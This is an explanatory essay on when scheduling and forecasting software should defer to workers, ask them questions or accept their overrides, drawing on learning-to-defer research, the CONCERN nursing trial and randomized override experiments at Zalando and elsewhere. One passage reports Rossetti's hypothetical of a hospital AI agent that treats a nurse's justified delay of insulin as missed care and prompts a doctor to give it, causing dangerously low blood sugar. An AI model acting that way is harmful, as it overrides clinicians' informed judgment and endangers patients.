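Suppose the software predicts 500 customers on each of two days, and the manager gives her own forecast a weight, w, of one half. On the first day she knows about a match and expects 700 customers, so she plans for 600. If 700 come, she is 100 short because she trusted the software too much. On the second day she expects 400, but only because she has a feeling that business will be slow, so she plans for 450. If 500 come, she is 50 short because she trusted the software too little. She should have set w close to 1 on the first day and close to 0 on the second.

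In three experiments, people made both of these errors when predicting demand. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the errors, because they could see whether it had already accounted for what they knew. A store could do this easily by displaying "includes weather and holidays, not local events" next to the forecast. The manager would then have a reason to change the forecast for the match but not for the rain.

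Labelling a forecast "AI" can also affect how people respond to it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger adjustments after a poor AI forecast than after an equally poor one from a traditional model. An error is a good reason to check the next forecast, but managers can't learn anything about tomorrow's customers from the label.

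### Whether experience predicts good overrides

Experience made the radiologists more willing to depart from the queue, and departures slowed them less. But the improvement was gradual. In the estimates behind the table, departing for a scan that was neither the quickest nor a matching one added about 8 percent to a new doctor's reading time. After 50,000 scans, it still added between 6 and 7 percent. At that rate, she would have to read well over 200,000 scans before such departures stopped slowing her down.

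This may be because doctors get poor feedback on their choice of order. A radiologist finishes a batch of X-rays and sees that it went smoothly, but never finds out how long the original order would have taken. So one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition is missing, even though she may be an excellent judge of the images.

A recent experiment is more favorable to experienced workers' judgment. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart at about 160 US stores. The researchers randomly gave some shoppers AI advice on where to find products and how to move through the store. Those shoppers picked items 3.29 percent faster, and their refund rate fell by 3.83 percent. Less experienced shoppers relied on the advice more but didn't consistently do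 better. Experienced shoppers were better at combining the advice with their own judgment, especially on complex trips and when they were busy.

The researchers randomized the advice but not the shoppers' experience, so people who have shopped for Instacart for years may have been good at it from the start, while those who weren't quit. One author also works for Instacart. But the result is plausible, because a shopper finds out within a minute whether the rice was where she expected it, which is much better feedback than a radiologist gets on how she orders her queue.

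The result also differs from that of the Yokohama taxi trial, where the app helped the least skilled drivers most. But that trial compared drivers by skill rather than by experience, as the Instacart study did, and experienced workers aren't necessarily more skilled.

These studies suggest that years of service are a weak guide to whose overrides a company should accept, though experience does seem to make people more confident in disagreeing. In another experiment from the special issue, ride-hail drivers were less likely to follow advice about where to go when it conflicted with their own past results at that place and time. Their memories might be good evidence or might reflect a few lucky evenings, and a company could tell which only from a record of how such choices turned out.

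Ibanez and colleagues, whom Zipkin quotes, suggested something similar for radiologists. Doctors could note when they depart from the assigned order and why they think it helps, and the practice could then test their ideas. If one doctor's way of grouping scans saved time, the practice could build it into everyone's queue so that doctors wouldn't have to spend 15 seconds looking for the next X-ray.

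## How a scheduler can learn to defer, accept overrides and ask

Store managers could improve on their software while radiologists mostly slowed themselves down, so a scheduler needs a way to decide, case by case, whose choice to use. The basic rule compares two expected losses:

defer if: worker's expected loss + cost of handing over < scheduler's expected loss

Losses can be measured in minutes, dollars or harm to a patient, as long as all three terms use the same unit. If a hotel attendant's order for cleaning her rooms will probably waste 5 minutes, the scheduler's order will probably waste 6, and handing over the decision takes half a minute, the scheduler should defer, because 5.5 is less than 6. If handing over took 1.5 minutes, the total would be 6.5, so the scheduler should keep the decision even though the attendant's order would probably waste less time.

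The arithmetic is trivial, but nobody knows the two expected losses in advance. Most of the research is about estimating them.

### Training a model to defer

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model pass on a case when it isn't confident. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this ignores how good the person receiving the case is. Their example is a model that does badly on a type of melanoma without the usual pigment. If the doctor does even worse on that type, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They call their alternative learning to defer, and it trains the model on the result of the whole system:

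total loss = sum over past cases of (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + γ)

Here s is 1 if the model hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a fixed penalty for each handover. Training adjusts the model's predictions and its choices of s to minimize the total. Rejection learning is the special case where the person's loss is the same for every case.

For a hotel, the past cases might show the following average losses in minutes, with a handover cost of 0.5:

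| Floor | Scheduler | Attendant | Attendant plus handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Hosting a conference | 9 | 5 | 5.5 |

If the two kinds of floor are equally common, always using the scheduler loses 6 minutes on average and always deferring loses 5. A model that learned to defer only on conference floors would lose 4.25.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a predictor together with a rule for handing cases to an expert. They illustrate the benefit with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained alone fits both groups badly. Trained with the handover rule, it can specialize in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. A hotel should use this method carefully, because a scheduler that has specialized in ordinary floors may schedule a conference floor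 very badly when the experienced attendant is off sick.

Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so the model divides 100 percent of its probability among the ordinary answers and deferring. For each training case, the loss is:

loss = −log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of deferring), with the second term included only if the expert was right

The model can reduce its loss by giving more probability to the right answer and, only when the expert was right, by giving some to deferring. Suppose the model's best answer is right 60 percent of the time for one kind of case, and the expert is right 80 percent of the time. With enough data, the model would give 44 percent of its probability to deferring (0.8 ÷ 1.8) and 33 percent to its best answer (0.6 ÷ 1.8), so it would defer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss leads to the best handover rule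 in general, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

The tests in these two papers involved tasks like classifying images, offensive language and chest X-rays, often with simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. The tests are decent evidence that the training works, but they don't show how well the method would do in a hotel.

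*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) asks why deferring should ever help, since it is unclear how a person could outperform the best possible prediction from the recorded data. One answer is that the person has information missing from the data, a possibility both earlier papers allow for. But the model has to decide whether to defer without seeing that information. It could learn that attendants tend to do better in the early morning, when many rooms are still occupied, but not that the guest in room A is sleeping in today.

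### Several workers, limited time and few examples

Much of the early work assumed one model and one expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers extended the training losses to several experts from 2023 onward. Sending each case to the expert likely to do best could overload the best one.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give each person or model a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best policy sends a case x to whichever of them, a, has the highest value of:

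expected performance of a on x − λ for a

The number λ is a "shadow price", a charge for using someone whose time is scarce. Imagine two charge nurses who review staffing problems, Ana and Ben, with these chances of making the right call:

| Case | Ana | Ben | Ana after a charge of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 60% | 80 |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 85 |

Ana is better at both hard and easy cases, so without a limit she would get every case. If she has time for only half of the cases, and half are hard, a 10-point penalty on assigning cases to her sends her the hard ones and gives Ben the easy ones. Together they are right 90 percent of the time, compared with 83.75 percent if the hospital assigned the cases at random.

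The software learns these percentages as results come in, and raises the penalty for choosing anyone who has had more than their share. In tests on images, text and bank records, this method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Random assignment is a weak baseline, however. In one test with medical images, the method's error rate was about 23 percent, while an optimistic benchmark that learned from all the test data in advance, and had no limits on shares, reached 16 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests assume immediate feedback, and that in real work, people's performance and their responses to assignments may change over time.

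Fixed shares also don't account for how busy the expert is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. Every question it sends makes later ones wait, so the best policy defers less as the queue grows. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in any round. With these values, the paper's formula implies that the model should never defer a question it has more than about a 69 percent chance of getting right, even when the queue is empty.

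The more serious problem they describe is that the system gets feedback only on the questions it defers. If the model happens to be right on the first few questions of some type, the system may stop deferring them and never get the feedback that would show the model is usually wrong. Their solution is to assume the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. With their settings, an unbroken run of about 40 correct answers would always be enough for the system to stop deferring a type of question. Relying on the model's own confidence instead can be much worse than doing that many reviews. On a set of medical questions, one model was right only 68 percent of the time when all 20 of its attempts agreed. Systems that treated such agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method.

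A scheduler that defers to attendants could have the same problem. If it stops deferring on ordinary floors after a few good mornings, the hotel won't see what the attendants would have done there. The scheduler should probably keep deferring on a small share of those floors.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts always answer correctly, which is unrealistic for tired people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the number of cases she has handled, and sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases that people handle. The maximum protects her from overload. The minimum could be useful because it keeps some feedback coming in and gives her enough practice to stay good at the work.

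New workers present another difficulty because the scheduler has few examples of their decisions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains one model on a small set of cases that each expert has answered. The model then predicts whether the expert would be right on other cases and learns further from its own confident predictions. This saves the expert's time, but a confident mistake about her could spread to many other cases, so a company should check some predictions against what she actually does.

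### What scheduling adds

A doctor's answer about one X-ray usually doesn't change the right answer for the next patient. Decisions in a schedule do affect each other. If an override saves one worker 5 minutes but makes two colleagues 3 minutes slower each, the team loses a minute:

5 − (2 × 3) = −1

The losses in the deference rule therefore have to include everyone's time. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) does this for a hospital that can deliver items by robot or by hand. The robots sometimes need help from staff. Whenever a request arrives, the software considers sending a person or any idle robot, simulates how the rest of the work would continue, and compares the totals:

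cost of an option = sum over all jobs of importance × minutes late

A robot that seems available can still be a poor choice, for instance if a porter has to leave an urgent job to help it. If the options tie, the software assigns the delivery to a person. It commits only to the request that has just arrived, so it can reconsider the others later.

A scheduler could evaluate an attendant's override in the same way, once she has entered any fact it lacks, such as a sleeping guest.

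A scheduler can also hand over a group of linked decisions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), an algorithm matches some patients itself and leaves the rest for a person to match. It uses a standard trial-and-error method to find how many to leave. The best number depended on how good people were at the task, and for one group of participants it was 15. A hotel could similarly let an attendant organize a whole corridor, so that most effects of her choices stay within it.

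Learning when to defer is also slower for a scheduler than for a diagnostic model. Once a doctor knows the true diagnosis, she can check both the model's answer and her own, but a hotel sees only the result of the task order it used. The most important outcomes may arrive late, such as an injury after months of pushing heavy carts.

Slow learning is a problem because workers and conditions change before it finishes. Suppose the time lost varies by about 5 minutes from one deferred case to the next. To estimate an attendant's average to within about a minute, a hotel needs roughly 100 cases. At two a week, that takes nearly a year, and the hotel may have renovated her floor by then. Pooling data from several attendants would be faster but would hide the differences between them.

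Some researchers do allow for changes in the experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests experts whose availability drifts and whose accuracy ranges from perfect to no better than guessing. A hotel attendant's skill probably won't change that much, but her usefulness to the scheduler could drop overnight if she moves to an unfamiliar floor. In that case the hotel should restart its estimate of her accuracy instead of waiting for the old average to fall.

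### When a question is worth asking

Deferring gives the worker the whole decision, though she may know only one relevant fact. The scheduler could ask for that fact and keep the decision. A question is worth asking if:

chance of useful private information × benefit of having it > cost of the question

An answer is useful if it would change the schedule. If a useful answer saves 8 minutes on average and asking takes half a minute, asking is justified when the chance of a useful answer is above 6.25 percent (0.5 ÷ 8). At 10 percent, for example, the expected saving is 0.8 minutes, which is more than the half minute spent asking.

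The scheduler should also compare asking with deferring. In the example at the start, the expected loss is 6 minutes if it decides alone and 5.5 if it defers. With a 10 percent chance of a useful answer, the expected loss from asking is 6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 5.7 minutes, so deferring is still better. With a 15 percent chance, it is 5.3 minutes, so the scheduler should ask.

The scheduler's choice of question also matters. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a method that breaks a decision into separate factors, asks a person only about selected ones, and combines the answers with the AI's output. For the three hotel rooms, "Is room A empty?" is better than "What order do you suggest?" because the attendant can answer it at a glance and the software can use the answer to search through all the orders. But a narrow question misses any fact that nobody thought to ask about, such as a flooded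 corridor, so the attendant also needs a way to volunteer information.

How long a question takes to answer depends on when it comes. An attendant standing at the linen closet may need half a minute. If she has to stop a heavy cart and take off wet gloves, answering might take a full minute, and the 10 percent chance would no longer justify asking. The worst case is an emergency on a hospital ward, when a nurse probably knows the most that isn't in the record but has the least time to answer. The Welsh ambulance dispatchers objected to constant data entry for this reason. In such cases the scheduler may have to defer, or make a choice that is easy to reverse later.

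Companies should also consider the total time workers spend answering the scheduler's questions. Forty half-minute questions take 20 minutes of a shift, and a worker on a strict quota loses that time unless her employer lowers the quota.

### Ways to accept an override

Workers will sometimes disagree with the scheduler when it has neither asked nor deferred, and one way to allow for this is to let them choose within limits. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The experiments tested forecasts rather than schedules, but the idea is easy to apply to schedules. Of the six possible orders for the hotel's three rooms, three meet every promised time: A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A. The hotel could let the attendant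 choose any of these. When the guest in A sleeps in, the attendant can pick B, C, A without having to explain, and the cost is 9 instead of 170.

Limits like this protect the front desk's promises and reduce the harm from a bad choice. They work less well when the scheduler lacks a fact that the limit depends on. If the guest expected in room C has cancelled and told only the attendant, all three permitted orders still prioritize C, and she needs a way to choose a different order.

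Reason codes are slower but give the scheduler more information. A code is most useful if software can act on it, so "occupied until 10:45" is much better than "other". It should also have an end time where possible, or the scheduler may avoid a closed bridge for weeks after it reopens. If the menu is too long, hurried workers will again press the first option. A short list with a voice note for anything unusual might be a reasonable compromise.

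After an override, the scheduler should replan the remaining work. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that assigns error checks to financial analysts. Managers can change its suggestions, and the software can run again during the day, taking account of work that is already assigned or partly done. The next run should keep the manager's changes, because she can't really override the software if it moves an analyst back after she has moved him to an urgent task.

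The software could also show the consequences before she confirms a change, for example "saves you 5 minutes, adds 3 minutes for each of two colleagues". She might then withdraw the override or give the fact that makes it worthwhile.

A different approach, which Alibaba's packing software used for boxes, is to choose advice that allows for departures. Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet study it in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, and the three rooms show why it also matters for sequences. Say the attendant always starts where the schedule tells her, but then has a chance p of going to the nearest remaining room instead of the next one on the list:

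- The schedule A, C, B costs 8 if she follows it. But the nearest room to A is B, so a departure produces A, B, C, which costs 58. The expected cost is 8 + 50p.
- The schedule C, B, A costs 10. The nearest room to C is B, which is next on the list anyway, so the cost is 10 whatever she does.

The hotel should recommend C, B, A if she departs from the list more than 4 percent of the time. This reduces the damage from her habit without arguing with her about it. As with the packers, though, the hotel should first find out whether she has a good reason for departing from the list.

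### Learning from an override log

Override records can be a badly misleading source for the chance and benefit in the asking rule if workers expect punishment for overriding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 room assignments are wrong for a reason the attendant can see, and correcting them would save an average of 8 minutes each. She may override 80 of them if she feels safe, but only the ten worst, which would save 20 minutes each, if she fears a warning.

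In the second log, she appears to know something useful 1 percent of the time, and it appears to be worth 20 minutes. By the asking rule, a half-minute question isn't worthwhile, because 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 minutes. The true figures are 10 percent and 8 minutes, which justify the question because 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 minutes. The log also records the other 90 bad assignments as accepted, so a model trained on it would learn to repeat them. Senior or unionized staff have less to fear from overriding, so their reasons will be overrepresented. Anyone may choose the code least likely to lead to an argument.

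Software can also treat a sensible deviation as neglect. Rossetti (2026), in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, describes a scenario in which a patient is due for insulin but the meal hasn't arrived. The nurse holds the insulin back, because without food it could lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously, and an hour later gives the patient crackers. An AI agent designed to shorten hospital stays detects only that the nurse hasn't followed the protocol. It prompts a junior doctor to give the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar becomes critically low. The scenario is hypothetical, but it supports Rossetti's warning to model builders not to assume that missing data means missed care.

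Employers can reduce these problems by keeping the override log separate from performance reviews, and by treating a worker's compliance without comment as weak evidence that the instruction was right. They could also ask a random sample of workers, in confidence, whether the schedule made sense, to better estimate how often workers keep quiet when it doesn't.

Even an honest log contains mistakes, so a scheduler shouldn't turn every repeated override into a rule. A sensible procedure might be:

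1. Group the overrides by reason and situation. Ten requests to skip a room could come from ten sleeping guests or from one broken lock.
2. Correct the data if that solves the problem. A wrong room size or a missing closure doesn't need a new rule.
3. Check whether workers who gain nothing from the override make it too. If only the people who avoid a long walk object to a distant room, convenience is a likely explanation.
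4. Try the change in some places and measure the results before using it everywhere.
5. Set a date to review the rule, since the reason for it may disappear.

Statistics can help with the small numbers. A common method, called shrinkage, reduces an average toward zero when it comes from few cases:

estimated saving = n ÷ (n + k) × average saving in n overrides

The number k is larger when individual results are noisier. With k at 10, three overrides that saved an average of 10 minutes each give an estimate of 2.3 minutes, while 30 such overrides give 7.5. This reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a shared habit or a saving that took up a colleague's time, so the third and fourth steps are necessary.

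### CONCERN and nurses' charting patterns

Because asking workers takes time and they need courage to override a scheduler, it would be useful if software could detect their judgment from what they already do. The best-tested example is CONCERN, a hospital early-warning system that uses nurses' charting patterns to estimate which patients may be getting worse. It does not assign work, so it is not a scheduler.

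Nurses often notice that a patient is deteriorating before routine measurements show it (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*). They record their worry in comments that colleagues rarely read. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that a nurse could once put colored paper in the front of a paper chart, but electronic records lack an equally visible signal. CONCERN is meant to provide such a signal.

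A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and at unusual times, and each check leaves an entry in the record. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses these patterns to produce a new risk score every hour. Doctors and nurses see the risk as low, medium or high. Nobody has to fill in another form or openly challenge a doctor, which avoids some of the fear that affects an override log.

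The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022 at four hospitals in two health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use CONCERN and 37 to continue with usual care. The CONCERN group had 33,024 adult patients and the usual-care group had 27,869. The trial excluded patients who were receiving only comfort care or had do-not-resuscitate orders.

In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent with CONCERN and 0.95 percent without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death per 250 patients, or about 130 fewer in the CONCERN group. The raw death rate was 42 percent lower with CONCERN, but Rossetti reports a 35.6 percent lower risk, presumably after adjusting for differences between the units. Patients in the CONCERN group also left the hospital more than half a day sooner, and their risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower.

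The risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care was 24.9 percent higher at any given moment. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* presents this as a benefit, because staff moved patients in time. However, the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed these transfers among the outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. The new interpretation is plausible because fewer patients died, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted the increase. In a small group of patients whose scores rose before a transfer, each hour of delay was associated with 28 percent higher odds of death.

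This is much stronger evidence than most of the schedulers in hotels, warehouses and hospitals have. Units did better with CONCERN than with usual care, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from nurses' worry, because no group received a similar alert based on vital signs alone. Rossetti, who led the work, is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

The model was more than 97 percent accurate, but never raising an alarm would also have been highly accurate, because most patients don't deteriorate. In ordinary acute care units, about 81 percent of the model's alarms were correct and it caught 64 percent of the cases. In intensive care, the figures were 43 and 59 percent. A low score from the model therefore isn't a good reason to dismiss a nurse who says she is worried.

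The signal also depends on nurses charting as they do now. If a nurse is too busy to chart, a patient could look safer, as with acuity scores. Somewhat reassuringly, Rossetti reports that when hospitals relaxed their documentation rules during the pandemic, nurses with heavy workloads kept recording essentials such as vital signs and dropped routine entries. But nurses wrote slightly fewer comments about patients whose main language wasn't English, so the model might be slower to detect worry about them. Software that charts automatically from sound and sensors could weaken the signal for all patients, since an entry would no longer mean that a nurse had chosen to check.

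A hospital could connect CONCERN to its scheduler so that, for example, when several scores on a ward rise, the scheduler asks the nurse in charge whether the ward needs help. The trial didn't test this. If extra entries brought extra staff, nurses on a short-handed ward would have a reason to chart more often, and the scores would gradually become a worse guide to which patients are in danger.

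## How to test whether deference helped

An override log doesn't record the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the choice that wasn't carried out. Suppose a hotel's log shows that the 100 tasks on which workers overrode the scheduler took 30 minutes each on average, while the rest took 24. Workers tend to override on difficult tasks, so those 100 might have taken longer than the rest under the scheduler's plan too. The overrides saved 400 minutes if the tasks would have averaged 34 minutes under that plan, but wasted 200 if they would have averaged 28.

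The adherence rate can't distinguish the two cases either, and a longer log only makes the wrong comparison more precise. The radiology researchers could partly avoid this problem because scans reached the doctors' queues at random, but most employers will have to introduce the randomness themselves.

### Honoring some overrides at random

The most direct method is to let workers propose overrides as usual, log each proposal, and then have the software honor or block it at random. Chance decides which proposals go ahead, so the two groups should be about equally difficult:

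effect of honoring = average result when honored − average result when blocked

If 100 honored proposals average 30 minutes and 100 blocked ones average 34, honoring saves about 4 minutes per task. If task times typically vary by 10 minutes, the margin of error is just under 3 minutes, so the real saving is probably between 1 and 7 minutes.

Some workers will ignore the block and do the task their own way. The hotel should still count those tasks as blocked. Dropping them would remove the cases where workers felt most confident, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

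This design also addresses Amazon's argument that it couldn't measure its staffing software's accuracy without enforcing the software's choices. If managers propose 1,000 overrides a month, blocking a random tenth would let Amazon see how the software's plan works out in 100 disputed cases. Managers would keep the other 900, and the trial could end after a few months.

Some overrides are too important to block for an experiment, such as a nurse's warning that a patient needs constant attention or a driver's report of a flooded road. The software should always honor these, so the results will apply only to the other overrides. Workers may start calling ordinary requests urgent if they know urgent ones always go through, so somebody should check a sample of the urgent requests afterwards.

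### Showing or hiding the advice

When a person has to make the final decision for legal or safety reasons, an experimenter can randomize whether that person sees the software's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a computed recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when it was hidden and 25 percent when it was visible. Seeing the recommendations didn't measurably change the judge's error rate, and they would have tended to do worse than the judge if the court had always followed them.

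Those errors are hard to measure. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects scheduling too. If a charge nurse calls in an extra nurse and the shift goes well, the hospital can't tell whether the ward would have coped without the extra nurse.

Randomization avoids this problem when the aim is to compare two ways of deciding. Suppose a hospital shows a staffing score on some shifts, chosen at random, and hides it on the rest. The share of shifts that would run short without an extra nurse is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups.

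| Per 100 shifts | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Extra nurse called in | 30 | 35 |
| No extra nurse, and the ward ran short | 8 | 5 |
| Extra nurse called in unnecessarily | 38 − N | 40 − N |
| Total errors | 46 − N | 45 − N |

With the score hidden, 8 of the N shifts that needed a nurse didn't get one, so N − 8 of the 30 calls were necessary and the other 38 − N were not. N is unknown, but it cancels when the two conditions are compared. If both kinds of error count equally, showing the score prevents one error per 100 shifts. If running short is five times as bad as an unnecessary call, the weighted error totals are 78 − N with the score hidden and 65 − N with it shown, which is a more convincing difference.

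The calculation assumes that the score affects the ward only through the decision to call a nurse. If nurses also work faster after seeing a bad score, the comparison will be biased. The people who decide with the score also need to be similar to those who decide without it, a condition that *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) includes in its formal treatment of disclosure. If a hospital shows the score only to its senior nurses, the comparison will include the effect of seniority as well.

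Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the software acting alone, though the software never decided a case alone in the bail trial. Some of the outcomes needed for this comparison are missing, so they calculated the best and worst results those outcomes could produce. The resulting range was often narrow enough to be useful.

### Randomizing whole shifts or floors

Randomizing task by task works badly when one assignment affects the next. If the software accepts an attendant's override for room A but blocks her override for room B, the time she starts B depends on what happened with A. An override may also take up a colleague's time, which would make the colleague's tasks look slow, whichever group they are in.

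The hotel can avoid most of this by randomizing larger units. On some mornings everyone on a floor can override, and on others nobody can. If floors share carts or an elevator, the whole building should switch together. Lyft tested its matching similarly, by alternating periods with it on and off.

Larger units also help because a person's response to advice on one case can depend on her other cases. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that someone who sees advice on only half of her cases may ignore it to keep her decisions consistent. She may also respond less once the software has been wrong often or has flagged more cases than she can handle. A trial that mixes cases with and without advice could then underestimate the advice's effect in everyday use. Raji and Liu support this with mathematical models and a simulation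 based on the bail data, so the size of the effect in a real workplace is still unclear.

Economists already use a two-level design that can test whether seeing advice more often changes how workers respond to it. A hotel would first randomly assign each attendant to see advice on, say, 20, 50 or 80 percent of her tasks, then choose those tasks at random. If attendants in the 80 percent group follow a larger share of the advice they see, exposure matters, and the hotel should rely more on that group's results when it predicts the effect of giving advice on every task.

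The drawback of larger units is that tasks on the same shift tend to go well or badly together, so each one adds less information:

effective number of tasks = number of tasks ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per shift, and ρ measures how similar tasks on the same shift are, from 0 to 1. With 100 shifts of 20 rooms, the 2,000 rooms give as much information as about 690 independent rooms if ρ is 0.1, and about 190 if ρ is 0.5. A hotel with one building and one month for the test may learn very little from it.

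### Blocking managers' price changes at Zalando

The best example of blocking overrides at random comes from pricing. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts for each country. Managers who specialize in a type of clothing can override it, but only to lower the price, and their discount applies in every country. They may notice a trend before the algorithm does, but they may also overlook that a coat sells well at full price in Norway.

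Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments at Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. The first covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the managers' price changes that ranked lowest in a profit-margin forecast. The researchers randomized groups of similar products, because shoppers who find one pair of boots expensive may buy another. They didn't tell the managers about the experiment, so the managers had no reason to change how they set prices.

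Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30 percent. Revenue fell by 60 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. The profit figure is easy to misread because Huelden and colleagues divided the gain by the size of the profit or loss that the products would otherwise have made, and in one half of the sample that was a loss. A gain of €237 therefore counts as 237 percent whether the products would otherwise have made €100 or lost €100.

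The experiment is good evidence that the overrides with the worst forecasts cost Zalando money over those two weeks. It doesn't show that managers' overrides were harmful on average, because it excluded the half with better forecasts. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a fashion discount. A manager may discount sandals in August because few people will want them in October, and the benefit could come after the experiment ends.

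The second experiment fixed the sampling problem. For 13 days it blocked all overrides on a random selection of products, out of about 650,000 in eight countries. These are the estimated effects on products for which managers had made an override:

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (could be zero) |
| Half with the worse forecasts | −21% | +10% (could be zero) |
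| Half with the better forecasts | −51% | −32% |

Blocking all of the managers' overrides brought no clear gain, and blocking the better half reduced profit by about a third. Anyone who had seen only the first experiment might have stopped managers from overriding and lost money.

The row for the worse half is puzzling because it covers the same kind of override as the whole first experiment. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment was too small to detect the benefit within this group, but the margin of error runs from about −9 to +30 percent, far below the first experiment's 237 percent. The countries and dates differed, and a percentage of a small or negative profit can vary widely, so the direction of the first result is more trustworthy than its size.

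Zalando could use the forecast to decide which overrides to honor. It could also let managers set different discounts in different countries, which might turn some bad overrides into good ones. A hotel or warehouse could likewise predict which overrides will save time and then test the prediction. Price overrides are easier to experiment with, though, because blocking a discount doesn't leave a worker waiting outside an occupied room.

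### Testing whether experts know something the data lack

An employer that can't run an experiment can still use its records to answer the narrower question of whether experts use information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It pairs cases that look identical in the algorithm's data, swaps the expert's judgments within each pair, and checks whether the judgments become less accurate.

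Suppose an experienced attendant predicts each morning which rooms will take more than 40 minutes, and other people then clean them. Two of the rooms look the same to the scheduler:

| Room | Scheduler's data | Her prediction | Result | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Standard, checkout, two nights | Slow | Slow | Quick |
| 418 | Standard, checkout, two nights | Quick | Quick | Slow |

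She made no errors, and the swap produces two. One pair is weak evidence, since a coin flip would have picked the slow room half the time. The chance of getting six out of six such pairs right by luck is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Pairs for which she made the same prediction twice don't count, because swapping them changes nothing. With real data, the software swaps each pair with probability one half, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

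Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to hospitalize each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine facts was also available. The doctors were correct about 55 percent of the time. A rule that hospitalized everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct 79 percent of the time, but it would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed to stay, compared with 1 percent for the doctors.

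Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts in the score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The doctors clearly knew something the score didn't include. For example, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this, because the doctors made more errors than the score overall. But the swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, so the extra knowledge mattered in only a small share of them. Some of that knowledge may also have been elsewhere in the patients' records, where better software could have found it.

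The test relies on two main assumptions:

- The paired cases must be the same, or very nearly the same, in the algorithm's data. If room 412 is a suite and 418 is a single, the attendant may be using information the scheduler already has. Close matches become rare as the number of recorded facts grows.
- The expert's judgment must not change the outcome. That is why someone else has to clean the rooms in the example. If the attendant cleans them herself, she might take longer over a room because she expects it to be slow.

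The second assumption is a serious limitation for scheduling, because an override is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to actions, using records from a Georgia State University program in which advisors helped students with support from software. In the paper, an action counts as expertly targeted only if it helps, the advisor chose it because of something the software lacks, and it helps more because of that choice.

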